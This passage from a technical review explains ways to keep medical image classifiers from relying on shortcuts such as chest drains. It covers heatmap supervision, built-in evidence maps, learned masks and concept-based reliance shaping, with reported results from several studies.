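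A fair comparison needs an ordinary classifier trained on the same data and several training runs of each, and it should isolate the effect of the loss on the map. Hong and colleagues report that their method beat six others on photographs from sources absent from the training data, which is the right kind of evidence. But they also trained the classifier on blends of two images, which could account for some of the gain. Where the images can be edited, changing only the shortcut cue in each one is a stricter test, because better recognition of the disease can raise accuracy even if the network uses the shortcut as before.

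Few of the medical studies include such a test. Faruqui and Dubey measured accuracy and overlap with boxes. Akter and colleagues had no version of the MRI data without its bias. Hossain and colleagues report better classification on eight medical datasets and planned tests on X-rays with altered brightness, contrast, blur and noise, but a classifier could pass those tests and still rely on a chest drain.

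The October 2026 study did run the test, by swapping the backgrounds of cat and dog photographs. This changed about 74% of the predictions. The rate was the same with the gate and with direct map supervision, even though the directly supervised network had 61.5% of its heatmap's heat on the animal.

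## Can a classifier be built so that its map is its decision?

Map supervision can fail because a network doesn't use its Grad-CAM map to compute its answer, so training can change the map without changing how the network decides. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that first compute an evidence map, a grid of scores for and against each disease, and then combine those scores into the class score. Because the class score is computed from the map, no separate method is needed to describe the decision.

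Wienholt and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument for such designs, that post-hoc explanations can mislead and models should be interpretable from the start. The loss of accuracy, a common objection to interpretable models, has mostly been small in recent medical studies, so the harder question is how much a built-in map explains.

### SoftCAM

Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *SoftCAM*, convert an ordinary convolutional network by changing only its last layers. For a ResNet-50 and an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the method works like this:

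1. Run the image through the network up to the last 2,048 feature maps, each 16 by 16 cells, and leave out the averaging that normally follows.
2. Replace the dense layer with a 1×1 convolution, which takes a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations in each cell. Each class has its own weights, so this gives one 16 by 16 evidence map per class.
3. Average each evidence map to get the class score.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which does the job of the sigmoid when there are several classes.

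The evidence maps keep their negative values, so they also show evidence against a disease. Training can include a sparsity penalty on the maps:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ |A|

Here A is the evidence in one cell for one class, and the sum covers all cells and classes. The penalty pushes weak evidence to zero. It also counts negative evidence, so evidence below zero can't stay hidden as it can with Grad-CAM.

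In the 2025 manuscript of the paper, Djoumessi and Berens tested the method on retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) for small deposits called drusen, and chest X-rays for pneumonia. They converted a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The converted networks' accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the ordinary networks' on every dataset, with or without the penalty. The largest drop was from 95.3% to 94.1%, for the ResNet with the penalty on X-rays.

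To score the maps, they divided each image into patches 33 pixels wide and took the 15 hottest. Precision is the share of these patches that overlap a clinician's markings. They also removed the patches one by one to get the deletion area (lower is better). These are the results for ResNet-50:

| | Retina photos, precision | Retina photos, deletion | OCT, precision | OCT, deletion | X-rays, precision | X-rays, deletion |
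|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SoftCAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SoftCAM with sparsity penalty | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The sparse version did far better on OCT scans, but on retina photographs both versions had worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM. The best deletion score on the photographs, 0.69, came from Guided Backpropagation, even though in some tests its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. The Grad-CAM maps come from the ordinary network, so the table compares different classifiers. The sparse network's low score on OCT scans may mean that it depends on fewer patches, not that its map describes it better.

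### What SoftCAM adds to a ResNet

An ordinary ResNet averages its feature maps and then takes a weighted sum. SoftCAM does these steps in the reverse order, which gives the same score. Without the penalty, SoftCAM's map is therefore the full class activation map, whose positive part Grad-CAM already shows.

The X-ray results fit this. The share of positive heat inside the radiologists' boxes was 52.6% for SoftCAM without a penalty and 52.5% for Grad-CAM. On OCT scans, SoftCAM's precision was three times as high as Grad-CAM's even without the penalty, but the formula can't explain that. The likely causes are differences between the two separately trained networks or differences in how the software processed the maps.

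The penalty changes the classifier. On X-rays it raised the share of heat inside the boxes to 65.4%, but the map covered less of the marked area. A ridge penalty, which shrinks evidence without forcing it to zero, lowered the share to 44.0% and raised coverage. Accuracy was about 95% in each case, so choosing between these penalties mainly changes how the classifier distributes its evidence.

SoftCAM makes a bigger difference to VGG-16, which has several dense layers with nonlinear steps between them. Because of those steps, the order of operations matters, and Grad-CAM's map isn't guaranteed to match the score. The converted network's map adds up to its score, and 46.1% of its positive heat fell inside the boxes, compared with 37.3% for Grad-CAM on the original network.

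A built-in map can be a Grad-CAM map. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) assign each class its own group of final feature maps and average the group to get the class's score. They prove that averaging a group's maps position by position gives exactly the Grad-CAM map for that class. A map isn't more faithful just because it is built-in, since the term only describes how the software obtains it.

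### From the evidence map back to the image

SoftCAM's sum is exact only at the evidence layer. Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that SoftCAM has the same wide receptive fields and coarse grid as Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, it also doesn't show which patterns produced the evidence.

MedicalPatchNet, by Wienholt and colleagues, solves the problem of wide receptive fields by cutting a chest X-ray into 64 square patches, running the same network on each patch separately and averaging the 64 scores. A patch that scores 6.4 adds 0.1 to the average, so replacing it with a patch that scores 0 lowers the average by exactly 0.1, whatever the other 63 contain. Neither Grad-CAM nor SoftCAM allows such a prediction about a change to the image itself.

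This independence reduced accuracy only slightly. Over ten findings, the average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same kind of network applied to whole images. Over all 14 findings in the dataset, it was 0.902 versus 0.911, with the largest drop for pneumonia. The hottest point on the map fell on the finding 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

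MedicalPatchNet can't combine distant signs, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. A cue that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's contrast settings, raises or lowers all the patch scores together, so the map can't single it out. How the network scores each patch is also still a black box. If a patch contains both a drain and a collapsed lung, its score doesn't show which one the network relied on.

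B-cos networks instead keep the whole image and express the score as an exact weighted sum of its pixels. *SIC* (2025) builds a classifier on them and tests it on chest X-rays, among other images. It proves that the classifier's explanations satisfy a set of axioms, including that the attributions add up to the output. But the network computes new weights for every image. Erasing a drain from an X-ray can therefore change the weights of all the other pixels, so the original sum doesn't predict how the score would change.

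In *One For All*, Naouar, Vogt and colleagues try to make the map correspond to the image through training. Their transformer gives each of 196 patches a contribution to each class and adds up the contributions. Because self-attention mixes information between patches, a patch's contribution could reflect something elsewhere in the image. They therefore hide random patches during training and add two losses. One rewards correct answers on the partly hidden images. The other pushes the contributions from the full image to predict the network's output when patches are missing.

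On nine medical datasets, accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the same architecture trained without these losses. The maps scored better than plain gradients and attention weights on every dataset, in a test that adds and removes patches in the map's order. Naouar and colleagues did not compare them with Grad-CAM. The network also learns only approximately to match each patch's contribution to the effect of hiding that patch, whereas MedicalPatchNet's architecture guarantees the match.

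### Learned masks

A network can also learn to discard parts of the image before it classifies it. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) adds small modules that produce a mask of zeros and ones for the feature maps at several depths. The network multiplies the feature maps by the masks and classifies from what remains. Training requires no hand-drawn outlines, because the modules learn from the class labels and, on some datasets, from a loss that limits how many mask cells stay active.

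AIM was tested on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds in which a network can use the background as a shortcut. When background and bird always matched in training, an ordinary ConvNeXt network had a worst-group accuracy of 39.6%. With AIM, the accuracy was 73.6% to 78.1%, depending on the settings. The gain is good evidence that the network relied less on the background with AIM, though AIM also adds layers that merge features from several depths, and these may account for part of it.

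The heatmaps would have been a poor way to detect this improvement. In the setting with 77.1% worst-group accuracy, 57.2% of the Grad-CAM heat fell on the bird, the same share as in the ordinary network.

The result may not hold for chest drains. Limiting the active area helps exclude a cue that fills the background, but a drain is compact, so a small mask could easily include it. Alshami and colleagues tested only ordinary photographs.

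A mask can also show exactly what reached the classifier without explaining its decision. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together: a selector, which receives the whole image and chooses the pixels to keep, and a predictor, which receives only those pixels. One method, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. A pixel's value doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, as if one position meant "three" and another meant "seven".

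To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly masked images, so it could not learn what the positions meant. Given L2X's pixels, it got only 11.4% of the digits right. When the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, not far above guessing. A pneumothorax classifier could produce such a code by detecting the drain and then keeping a particular patch of healthy lung.

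They try to remedy this by also training the predictor on random masks. On the digits, this gave 93.8% accuracy with the method's own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. One For All also trains on random masks, whereas AIM trains its masks and classifier together. There is no evidence that AIM's masks encode the answer, but inspecting them wouldn't rule it out. The evidence for AIM is its accuracy when the background is misleading.

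### An exact map of a shortcut

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) bases each diagnosis on a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of the disease. A generator network produces these changes. A second network, trained to tell the edited X-rays from real ones without the disease, pushes the generator towards realistic edits, and a penalty keeps the edits small. Attri-Net then shrinks the map to 10 by 10 cells and computes the probability of disease from a weighted sum of those 100 numbers.

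The researchers also trained a guided version, with a loss that penalized heat outside the area where experts had marked the disease. Most training X-rays had no markings, so the researchers combined the markings from other patients into one mask per disease.

| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ResNet-50 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| AUROC, Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
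| AUROC, guided Attri-Net | 0.848 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Share of heat on the disease, Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| Share of heat on the disease, Attri-Net | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Share of heat on the disease, guided Attri-Net | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |

Attri-Net's maps distinguish patients with a disease from those without it. When the researchers compared the map of one patient with the disease to the maps of three patients without it, 68% to 95% of the heat was in the diseased patient's map, depending on the dataset. For Grad-CAM the share was 18% to 23%, below the 25% that four indistinguishable maps would give. But without guidance, Attri-Net put little more of its heat on the disease than Grad-CAM did. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided classifier was using irrelevant features, which would also explain why guidance lowered the AUROC. The combined masks may also have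 excluded some real evidence.

They then planted a shortcut by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. Attri-Net learns an average map for each disease during training, and the text was legible in the map for an enlarged heart. The hottest tenth of that map covered 74.7% of the text's pixels. A developer could hardly miss the problem, but making the map part of the decision did not stop the classifier from learning the shortcut. Similarly, in one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax and its map traced the chest drain.

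When Sun and colleagues retrained Attri-Net with a loss that penalised heat outside the centre of the image, the map's coverage of the text fell from 74.7% to 0.2%. This is stronger evidence than the same change in a Grad-CAM map would be, because Attri-Net's diagnosis depends entirely on its map. But the generator still receives the whole X-ray, so it could respond to the text by drawing changes over the heart, which would add to the weighted sum as evidence of disease. The losses that favour small, realistic edits discourage this but don't rule it out. Sun and colleagues inferred the reduced reliance from the map. A direct test would add the text to X-rays of normal hearts and check whether the diagnosis changes.

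## How does steering a model's internal features during training work?

Feature steering during training acts on the network's internal features, so it can target a chest drain wherever it lies in the image, and even a cue without a location, such as the exposure of an X-ray. Heatmap penalties and built-in maps control where a classifier's evidence appears, so they can't separate the drain from a collapsed lung in the same cell of the map.

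Fel and colleagues call their version reliance shaping. The developer finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept, then trains the classifier with a penalty on how much its output depends on that direction.

### Finding a concept direction

Write z for the list of activations that a network computes for an image at one chosen layer. To find the direction for a chest drain, the developer averages z over X-rays with a drain, averages it over X-rays without one, and subtracts:

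δ = mean of z with a drain − mean of z without a drain

v = δ / length of δ

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (2, 5) in images with a drain and (2, 1) in images without one. The difference is (0, 4), since only the second activation is higher with a drain. Scaled to length 1, this gives the concept direction v = (0, 1). In a real network, v contains hundreds of numbers. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the products gives z·v, which measures how strongly the concept is present in an image.

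The disease should be equally common in both groups of X-rays. Otherwise the difference also contains signs of the disease, and the penalty will make the classifier rely less on them. The developer needs drain labels only for these X-rays, not the whole training set.

### The penalty

Training then minimises

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

where ν measures how much the class score depends on the concept in one image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fel and colleagues tested seven ways to compute ν, including these three, in which s(z) is the class score as a function of the activations:

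| Version | ν |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z)·v |
| Gradient × input | (∇s(z)·v) × (z·v) |
| Shuffle | s(z with another image's value of z·v) − s(z) |

The gradient version measures how fast the score changes as the activations move along v. Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the amount of the concept in the image. Shuffle replaces the image's value of z·v with another image's, keeps the rest of z the same, and measures the change in the score.

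The loss squares ν, so it counts evidence against the disease as much as evidence for it. Grad-CAM's displayed map leaves out the evidence against. The gradient version is essentially a penalty that *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) had already used. Ross and colleagues' penalty on pixel gradients works similarly, but needs marked pixels instead of a concept direction.

### Two features that always agree

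Take a classifier with two internal features, one for the disease and one for the drain. Each is +1 if present and −1 if absent. In training, they always agree, and the class score is a weighted sum of the two. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) then fit the training data equally well:

| Patient | Features (disease, drain) | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and drain, in training | (+1, +1) | +3 | +3 |
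| Neither, in training | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| Healthy lung with a drain | (−1, +1) | +1 | −3 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | (+1, −1) | −1 | +3 |

The first set of weights misclassifies both new patients, and the second classifies both correctly. The task loss is the same for both sets because it depends only on the scores in the first two rows.

The penalty can distinguish weights (1, 2) from weights (3, 0). The drain's direction is (0, 1), so the gradient along it is the drain's weight. With weights (1, 2), the gradient is 2 and the penalty is 2² = 4. Gradient × input also gives a penalty of 4, because the drain feature is always +1 or −1. With shuffle, if half the patients have a drain, half the swaps change nothing and the other half change the score by 4, so the average squared change is 16/2 = 8. With weights (3, 0), all three penalties are zero.

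Fel and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed activations, and some set of weights achieves the lowest possible task loss without using the concept, then all seven penalties lead to the same solutions at any strength above zero. If no such weights exist, perhaps because the drain is easier to recognise than the disease, reducing reliance on the concept means giving up some training performance, so the choice of λ matters.

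In the example, the direction has to come from patients outside the training set. In the training data, the average features are (+1, +1) for patients with a drain and (−1, −1) for patients without one, so the difference is (2, 2). Penalising that direction would push the sum of the two weights towards zero. At zero, every training patient would get the same score, and the classifier would have learned nothing about the disease. Finding the right direction therefore takes some images that show the drain without the disease or the disease without the drain.

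The three versions can give different results when the score isn't a simple weighted sum. The hypothetical network that the pixel-gradient penalty missed added 3 to its score for a visible drain, but its gradient was zero with or without one. The gradient and gradient × input versions would also miss this reliance on the drain. Shuffle would detect it, because swapping the drain signal between a patient with a drain and one without changes the score by 3.

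### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues tested the method on their own version of the Waterbirds pictures. All 2,066 training birds had a matching background, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the label just as well as the bird did.

The test set contained 256 other birds, each shown once on land and once on water. The researchers reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. They fine-tuned all layers of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, together with a small classifier on top.

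The background direction came from pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Since the bird was the same in each pair, the average difference in activations was due to the background. This step needed no bird labels, but it used pictures with mismatched backgrounds, which the main training set lacked.

Averaged over three training runs, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty on the last layer's output, depending on the version of the penalty. Applying the penalty at an intermediate layer instead gave results from 85.9% for gradient × input to 93.8% for shuffle.

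In Grad-CAM maps for waterbirds on land, the worst group, the heat spread over the background after ordinary training but concentrated on the bird after training with gradient × input. The researchers also generated images that produced a high score for each class. The ordinary network's images showed mostly branches and water, while the steered networks' images showed birds.

Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is much stronger evidence than the maps, which are selected examples. Heatmaps can also move without a change in what the network relies on, as Heo and colleagues showed by altering networks. A network that relies heavily on the background can't do well on both land and water, whatever its map looks like.

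Because the test images are paired, the accuracy in each group also limits how often swapping the background can change a network's answer. A network that is at least 97.7% accurate in every group misclassifies at most 2.3% of waterbirds on water and at most 2.3% on land, so swapping the background can change its answer for at most 4.6% of waterbirds. The same limit applies to landbirds. In the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, swapping the background still changed about 74% of predictions after map supervision. The two experiments used different images and networks, so these figures aren't a direct comparison of the methods.

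This test was favourable because the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, could show the same bird on two backgrounds, and started from a network that already represented birds well. For chest drains, a developer would have to balance groups of patients or edit images instead.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

A developer could train a probe to detect the concept and use the probe's weights as the direction, instead of subtracting averages. This is often a poor choice because the weights that best detect a drain may not point in the direction a drain moves the activations.

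Suppose a layer has these two activations:

first activation = drain + exposure

second activation = exposure

If exposure doesn't depend on the drain, the best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which recovers the drain exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), up to scale. But adding a drain changes only the first activation, so the mean difference points along (1, 0).

Suppose a disease classifier adds the two activations. Its gradient along the probe's direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero, even though adding a drain raises the score by 1. A penalty along (1, 0) would detect this reliance on the drain and push the first weight towards zero.

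Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that trained probes often have this problem. A probe uses every activation that helps separate the two groups, including those that only cancel out unrelated variation. Its direction also depends on how the activations are scaled. When they multiplied the activation that carried the concept by 1,000 in an artificial example with two activations, the probe's direction turned away from the concept, while the mean difference still pointed along it.

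They then planted cues in images and measured how adding a cue changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, the mean difference matched this change better than the probe did, although the probe was better at detecting the cue.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how closely each direction matched the average change in activations in a VGG-16. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The mean difference scored above 0.9, while directions from trained probes scored below 0.6. Yet heatmaps of where each direction was active all highlighted the planted cues about equally well. A heatmap that marks the right cue therefore does not confirm that the direction is suitable for a penalty.

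Fel and colleagues found that the choice of direction also affected the result of steering. They froze DINOv2 so only the classifier on top could change, and used gradient × input with the same penalty strengths for both directions. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the mean difference and about 80% when it came from a trained probe.

They also tested a family of directions that maximise

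R² × Vᵞ

where R² measures how well z·v predicts the concept, V is the variance of z·v, and the exponent γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 this gives the best linear detector, and at γ = 1 the mean difference. Worst-group accuracy was only about 61% to 63% at γ = 0, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell at higher values. The likely reason is that the best detector favours combinations of activations that vary little for any other reason. A penalty on such a quiet direction leaves the classifier free to use the background through other, more variable ones.

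### Using a concept less, or erasing it

A developer could also try to erase the concept from the activations. The simplest way is to subtract the part that lies along v:

z without the concept = z − (z·v)v

In the two-feature example, this sets the drain feature to zero for every patient. Even a classifier with weights (1, 2) would then diagnose all four kinds of patient correctly, because it could no longer detect the drain. But the weight of 2 would remain, because a weight on an erased feature has no effect on the loss during training and so keeps its starting value. It could affect the score again if the developer later stopped erasing the feature.

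Reliance shaping reduces the drain's effect on the score but lets the network keep representing the drain. This can be useful because a hospital may want the same network to report tubes and pacemakers, and a developer may want to monitor whether patients have drains. Erasing one concept can also remove others that share its direction, which *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) calls collateral damage.

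In the experiment with the frozen DINOv2, both penalties and erasure stopped the classifier from using the background. All seven penalties raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original direction could still detect the background as well as before. Three erasure methods reached similar accuracy, but detection along that direction fell to near chance.

The distinction is less clear when the encoder, the part of the network that produces the activations, can also change. In that case, the plain gradient penalty kept the background readable, with an AUROC near 1, but the penalties with the highest accuracy brought the AUROC close to chance. Training can reduce gradient × input by lowering either factor. The gradient falls if the classifier stops using the background, and the input falls if the encoder stops representing the background along v. Fel and colleagues kept the background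 readable by blocking the training signal through the input factor.

Erasing a concept along one direction doesn't always remove it either. The researchers applied an erasure method called LEACE at an intermediate layer of DINOv2. LEACE makes the average activations equal for land and water backgrounds so that a linear detector, which uses a weighted sum of activations, can't tell them apart. A newly trained linear detector had an AUROC of only 0.59 at that layer, but a more flexible detector still scored above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again two layers later.

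### When the representation shifts

A penalty on one fixed direction can fail if the encoder keeps learning. Suppose the classifier has weights (3, 0), and further training changes the first feature from "disease" to "disease + 2 × drain". For a healthy patient with a drain, the first feature is now −1 + 2 = +1, and the score rises from −3 to +3. The penalty along the old direction, (0, 1), is still zero because the second weight is still zero.

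Fel and colleagues observed such a shift in the bird experiment. When they held the direction fixed, worst-group accuracy improved at first, but the network's background direction moved away from the one they were penalising. Using the background still helped the network with the task, and the penalty blocked only one way of representing it.

Recomputing the direction during training helps. In the example, a new mean difference would include the first feature, so the penalty would apply again. In the main bird experiment, the researchers updated the direction every 100 training steps. In a separate test of gradient × input, updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%, where it stayed. With updates every 5,000 steps, the network's reliance on the background increased again between updates.

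Updating the direction more often can still fail. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased a concept along its latest direction. When they updated the direction at least every 10 steps, the network kept using the concept but learned to represent it in a form that no weighted sum could detect. A mean difference can't find a concept in this form because the averages with and without the concept are the same. The experiment used erasure instead of a penalty and had only one training run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

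Dreyer and colleagues keep the concept direction from shifting by freezing the chosen layer and all the layers before it, but the classifier then has to work with the features those layers already produce. If these features represent the disease poorly, the penalty can remove the shortcut without putting anything useful in its place. In *intentional design*, an essay about its approach, Goodfire sees most of the early benefit in steering models after their initial training, when most of their internal structure has already formed.

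A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that steering worked, because it shows only that the score is insensitive to one direction, measured in one way. As with map supervision, the real test is accuracy on images that show either the drain or the disease but not both.

### Choosing what to penalise

With reliance shaping, a developer has to identify which concepts are shortcuts and find examples of them. Penalizing reliance on the drain may not reduce reliance on other cues, such as text markers or heart monitor wires.

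Other methods can help when examples are scarce. *Discover and Cure* (2023) describes a bank of possible shortcut concepts and uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures for each. But its directions come from trained classifiers, so they may have the problem Pahde and colleagues identified. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of images that differ only in the unwanted attribute and penalises differences in how much each feature contributes to the classification.

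A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the common Top-K version, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies to vision transformers, it works like this:

1. An encoder calculates a value for every feature in the dictionary.
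2. The autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations.

Training minimises the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. Since each image patch activates only a few features, a person can look at the patches that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. For chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues used an AI agent to do this.

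Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, along which it changes the activations. The two directions usually differ, just as a probe differs from a mean difference. Fel and colleagues recommend the decoder direction for steering.

The features also allow more specific rules. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 300 features on DINOv3 and used it to steer classifiers for everyday photographs. One rule for golf balls was to rely on the tee if there was one and on the ball otherwise. The software applied each part of the penalty only when the relevant feature was active.

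To check the result, they covered parts of the photographs. In photographs with a tee, covering the tee lowered the golf ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a classifier steered to rely only on the ball, covering the tee did not lower the score, and covering the ball lowered it by about 50%.

The same method can make a classifier rely on the wrong thing. The researchers steered one chainsaw classifier towards the saw and another towards the wood. Covering the wood lowered the second classifier's score by about 75%, while covering the saw hardly changed it. Someone who mislabels a sign of disease as a shortcut could train a medical classifier to ignore that sign.

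Some methods don't need shortcut labels. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a generative model to separate the factors that vary between images, then penalises the classifier's sensitivity to the shortcut factors. It reports good worst-group accuracy even when the training data contain no examples that contradict the shortcut. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) instead aims to preserve the useful features already in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It uses autoencoder features to limit how CLIP changes during further training.

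### Earlier penalties on internal features

Dreyer and colleagues compared their internal gradient penalty with three alternatives. The first was Ross and colleagues' penalty on pixel gradients. The second added the concept to every image's activations during further training, which teaches the network to ignore it. The third adjusted each image's activations along the concept direction to the average level of images without the concept, leaving the weights unchanged.

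One task used ImageNet photographs. The researchers had added a timestamp to half of the training pictures of a fish called a tench, so the network learned to associate timestamps with that fish. The other task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where collars were less common among people with blonde hair. These are the accuracies for a VGG-16:

| | Objects, no timestamp | Objects, timestamp added | Hair, all photographs | Hair, photographs with a collar |
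|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 43.5% | 93.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixel-gradient penalty | 68.6% | 49.6% | 93.7% | 91.2% |
| Adding the concept during training | 67.7% | 60.9% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| Adjusting activations at use | 68.3% | 62.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| Internal gradient penalty | 68.5% | 62.6% | 93.6% | 92.6% |

The internal penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost to the timestamp and hardly changed performance on other photographs. Accuracy with a timestamp was still about 6 percentage points lower than without one. The model may still have relied somewhat on the timestamps, or they may have covered useful parts of the photographs.

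The internal penalty also added less training time than the pixel penalty, about 20% for VGG-16 compared with about 73%. Both need extra computation because the loss itself contains a gradient, but the internal penalty only requires tracing the gradient back to the chosen layer.

Dreyer and colleagues could also limit the penalty to one class. A timestamp is irrelevant to identifying a tench, but ImageNet also includes digital clocks, which the network recognises partly from similar features. When the penalty applied only to the tench score, the network kept its accuracy on clocks and other related classes. Adjusting the activations for every class made the network worse at recognising those related classes.

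### Editing a finished model

Adjusting activations while a model is in use is also called steering, but it doesn't train the model. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used it on three models that write chest X-ray reports. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, then switched off one feature at a time and counted the clinical errors in the resulting reports. A feature went on the "suppress" list if switching it off reduced errors, and on the "boost" list if doing so increased them.

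While a model writes a report, the software sets the suppressed features to zero, doubles the boosted ones, and changes the activations as follows:

new activations = old activations + α × (reconstruction after the edit − reconstruction before it)

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Using the difference between the two reconstructions cancels the autoencoder's own errors. On a combined measure of report quality, the three models improved by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% relative to their original scores.

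The edits require no retraining, and a hospital could undo them immediately. But they leave the model's weights unchanged, so any unwanted reliance returns as soon as the software stops making them. Reliance shaping changes the weights, and the finished classifier runs without the penalty or the concept direction.

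## Has feature steering changed what medical classifiers rely on?

Fel and colleagues tested reliance shaping on chest X-rays and bird images. This method penalises a classifier for using a chosen direction in its activations. The steered pneumothorax classifiers did better on patients for whom the chest drain was a misleading cue, so they probably relied on the drain less. But the test was small, and simpler methods also worked.

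### A drain in every case

The images came from CheXpert. The researchers chose 1,152 training X-rays, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The test set had 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. The researchers used a validation set with the same composition to choose the penalty strength and other settings.

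The encoder was RAD-DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on chest X-rays. The researchers froze it, averaged its output tokens into a list of 768 numbers and trained only a linear layer on top. Steering could therefore change how the classifier weighted existing features, but not the features themselves.

With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. A classifier that detected drains perfectly and used nothing else would have scored 0%, so this one probably used some signs of the disease too. The same linear layer reached 56.0% when the researchers trained it on data with equal numbers from all four groups.

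The drain direction was the mean difference over 600 other X-rays, 150 from each group. Penalising it closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0%. Erasing it worked about as well, which Fel and colleagues expected for a linear layer on a frozen encoder. So the experiment gives no reason to prefer steering to erasure if accuracy is all that matters.

### Finding the shortcut automatically

The researchers also tried to find the shortcut without telling the software which X-rays had drains:

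1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's output tokens, with 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one.
3. For each feature, they showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. The model scored the feature from 0 to 10.
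4. They used the features that scored at least 8 to estimate which of the 600 X-rays contained the shortcut, and computed a direction from the differences.

They wrote two versions of the prompt for step 3. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked whether the feature marked a tube or line. This version selected 24 features. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, such as a medical device or text on the image. This version selected 38 features, including 18 of the 24. Besides drains, the 38 features marked things such as heart monitor leads, printed markers and image borders.

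In step 4, the software ranked the X-rays by how strongly the selected features responded. It ranked patients with and without a pneumothorax separately, so the disease would be equally common on both sides of the comparison. It then paired X-rays from the top 40% of each ranking with X-rays from the bottom 40%. The average difference over these 240 pairs gave the main direction, and the researchers added other directions along which the differences varied most.

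A penalty along a single direction can miss part of a drain's effect. Suppose a drain on the left changes two activations by (4, 2) and a drain on the right changes them by (4, −2). The average change is (4, 0), so the penalty acts along (1, 0). A classifier with weights (0, 1) then incurs no penalty, even though a left drain raises its score by 2 and a right drain lowers it by 2. Adding a penalty along (0, 1) would discourage this reliance on drains.

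Some classifiers steered with several directions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data. The language model may have contributed little to this, because eight directions also worked better than one when the researchers chose the pairs using drain labels. But it did identify the right features. The eight directions from either prompt contained about 98% of the length of the direction computed from drain labels, whereas eight random directions among 768 would contain about 10%.

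The language model received no drain labels, but the procedure still depended on them. The researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose settings on the validation patients. In the main training set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, so step 4 could only have compared more visible drains with less visible ones. A hospital with no drain labels could use steps 1 to 3 to discover the problem, but correcting it would be harder.

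### Twenty-five patients per group

An accuracy of 56% in a group of 25 means 14 correct answers. The standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) ≈ 0.10

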